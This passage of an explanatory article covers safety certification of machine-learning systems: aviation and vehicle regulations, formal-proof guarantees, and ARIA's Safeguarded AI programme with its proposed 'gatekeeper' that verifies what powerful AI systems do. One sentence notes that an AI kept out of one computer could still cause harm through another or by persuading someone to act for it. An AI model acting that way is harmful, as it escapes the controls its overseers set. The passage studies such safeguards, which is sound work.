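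The value of r is hard to justify, and data can supply only part of it. If the engineers thought beforehand that all values of p were equally likely, ten hazards in 1,000 steps leave a probability of about 0.9% that p is above 0.0202, the limit for the original claim. This calculation assumes that the list of transitions is complete. Someone has to judge the risk of omissions that nobody has thought of, perhaps from past experience. If two of the company's 40 earlier models turned out to lack an important transition, 5% is a reasonable starting point. The posterior validity computed for vision-based systems is also the right kind of number for r, but only if it covers the whole model rather than a typical cell.

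### What certifiers ask for

Regulators now ask about most parts of such a certificate, though mainly in words rather than numbers. In Europe, rules specific to machine learning in aviation are still proposals. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its current guidance, Issue 02 of a concept paper, in March 2024, covering systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight. In November 2025 the agency proposed detailed specifications. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that it had not responded to the public comments by September 2026. A June 2026 draft of Issue 03 adds reinforcement learning and operations without a person present, so the guidance for a drone that flies alone under a policy trained by reinforcement learning is still a draft.

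In September 2026, EASA (2026) described what it expects to aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific. Applicants need evidence that a system works safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain". The agency suggests that authorities ask:

- what the boundaries of that domain are, and what the system should not be used for;
- whether the validation evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions;
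- how the applicant chose the data and made sure that they are representative;
- how the applicant will detect drift and unexpected behaviour after deployment.

These questions match the certificate's rows on coverage, evidence and voiding events, but none covers how to combine a proved bound with doubt about the model. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner (2026) also finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about a system's operation into evidence about its neural network.

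EASA also says that an AI tool may not need its own approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output. By this reasoning, a company could use an unapproved AI system to search for a safety proof if a separate program checks the result, but that program would need the scrutiny instead.

The European Union already has binding rules for driverless vehicles. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* includes principles for judging whether simulation tools are credible enough to use as evidence, and specifies the documents that manufacturers must provide. A United Nations regulation on driver assistance has a similar annex. An EU approval normally covers at most 1,500 new vehicles of each type a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* prepares for approvals that cover unlimited numbers of cars that park themselves, and sets extra requirements for those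 cars.

These parking rules show why a reader has to compare the property with the evidence. A car that parks itself must avoid "all collisions" with road users and obstacles in its path, which is a yes-or-no guarantee. The evidence comes from a list of test scenarios, and the approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria. In several scenarios, testers place the "smallest relevant object" in the car's way, for example behind a curve or at the bottom of a ramp. The manufacturer specifies this object, which the regulation defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. If a manufacturer specified an object the size of a standing five-year-old, these tests would provide no evidence about a crawling baby, although the requirement still covers the baby. The authority could demand a further scenario to test this if it noticed the gap.

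The new UN rules for automated driving are broader but not yet in force. The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted them on 24 June 2026, but the United Nations (2026) will treat the regulation as adopted only if countries don't object within six months of a notice sent no earlier than 28 July, so it can't take effect before late January 2027. Guidance on interpreting it was still a draft in 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation*, 2026).

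New global rules for driverless vehicles require manufacturers to show that the system poses no unreasonable risk and that their test environments, including simulators, meet strict credibility criteria, according to Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a companion regulation requires evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads, as well as monitoring after deployment.

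Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained in March that the drafts rely less on strict pass/fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring and safety case (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). A safety case is a structured argument that links each safety claim to its evidence, and a proof can support one of these claims.

### How far such guarantees can reach for advanced AI

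A parking car has a top speed of 30 km/h and operates in a small, known area. People disagree about whether similar guarantees are possible for powerful AI systems that do research, write software or advise governments.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose to build safety guarantees for AI systems from three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model. In the notation of the car example, the world model corresponds to α, the specification to Q, and the verifier's proof to the proof of P → [α]Q.

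Critics object that no adequate world model exists. To prove that a newly designed strand of DNA can't harm anyone, for example, we would need a model of every way it could affect a human body. Similarly, we can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, but to prove that its network traffic never triggers an unknown bug in someone else's server, we would need a model of that server.

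Even if physicists already know the laws behind everyday events, as some supporters argue, knowing them doesn't provide a usable model. Nobody can calculate from particle physics how a crowd or an immune system will behave, and engineers mostly rely on approximations tested under limited conditions. Someone still has to show that each approximation holds where the AI system will act.

A safety proof can use a conservative model, such as the interval models of the drone, instead of an accurate prediction. But if nobody knows what a new molecule does in the body, a conservative model has to assume it could be poisonous, and then no proof of safety is possible. Conservative models therefore work best when the unknown quantities have known limits, such as a maximum wind speed.

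Supporters can also prove narrower properties than "the AI system never causes harm". For example, they can prove that it can't read a certain cryptographic key or send a command that overloads a pump. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann points to HACMS, an American defence research programme. Its verified components, including an operating system core called seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, among them a helicopter that carries people. Such proofs are clearly useful, but an AI system kept out of one computer could still cause harm through another, or by persuading someone to act for it.

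Supporters also cite aircraft collision avoidance as a precedent. ACAS X advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Platzer and his colleagues proved conditions under which this advice keeps two aircraft apart. They compared these conditions with the advice from the version then under development and found cases where it conflicted with their theorem. The proof led to a useful finding about a real system, even though its model contains little more than the two aircraft's positions and speeds.

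However, that model assumes that pilots begin to respond to the advice within a set delay and accelerate up or down at no less than a set rate until they reach the advised climb or descent. In 2002, two aircraft with an older system, TCAS, approached each other over Überlingen in Germany. TCAS advised one crew to climb, but they followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. The other crew descended as TCAS advised, and the aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board. A proof like the one for ACAS X would not have covered this collision, because it assumes that both crews follow the advice.

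The precedent therefore supports proofs of narrow properties in well-understood physical settings. It gives much less support to proofs that depend on how people behave, and many risks from advanced AI depend on that behavior. For example, if an AI system advises a government, its effects depend almost entirely on what officials do with the advice.

Safeguarded AI, the research programme that Dalrymple started at the British funding agency ARIA, has also narrowed its aims. Its original plan was to show that advanced AI can work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he cancelled the part that would have trained specialised AI for this work because general models had improved faster than he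 expected and he thought they would soon have many of the needed abilities.

Ammann now directs the programme, and Dalrymple advises it. As of May 2026, the programme had moved the £18 million set aside for training to tools that help AI agents write and check proofs. Ammann considers international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. Its first focus is cybersecurity, and one possible demonstration is a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and water systems. It plans to move on to physical systems such as energy networks as the tools mature. The programme ends in late 2027.

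Ammann expects that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to check. The arithmetic above supports this, since easier proofs lower only b. Some of the planned tools could also lower r, including ones that reveal hidden assumptions and monitors that compare observations with the model. Ammann also lists as unsolved the problem of how a regulator who took no part in the verification can know that a proof is about the system in front of them.
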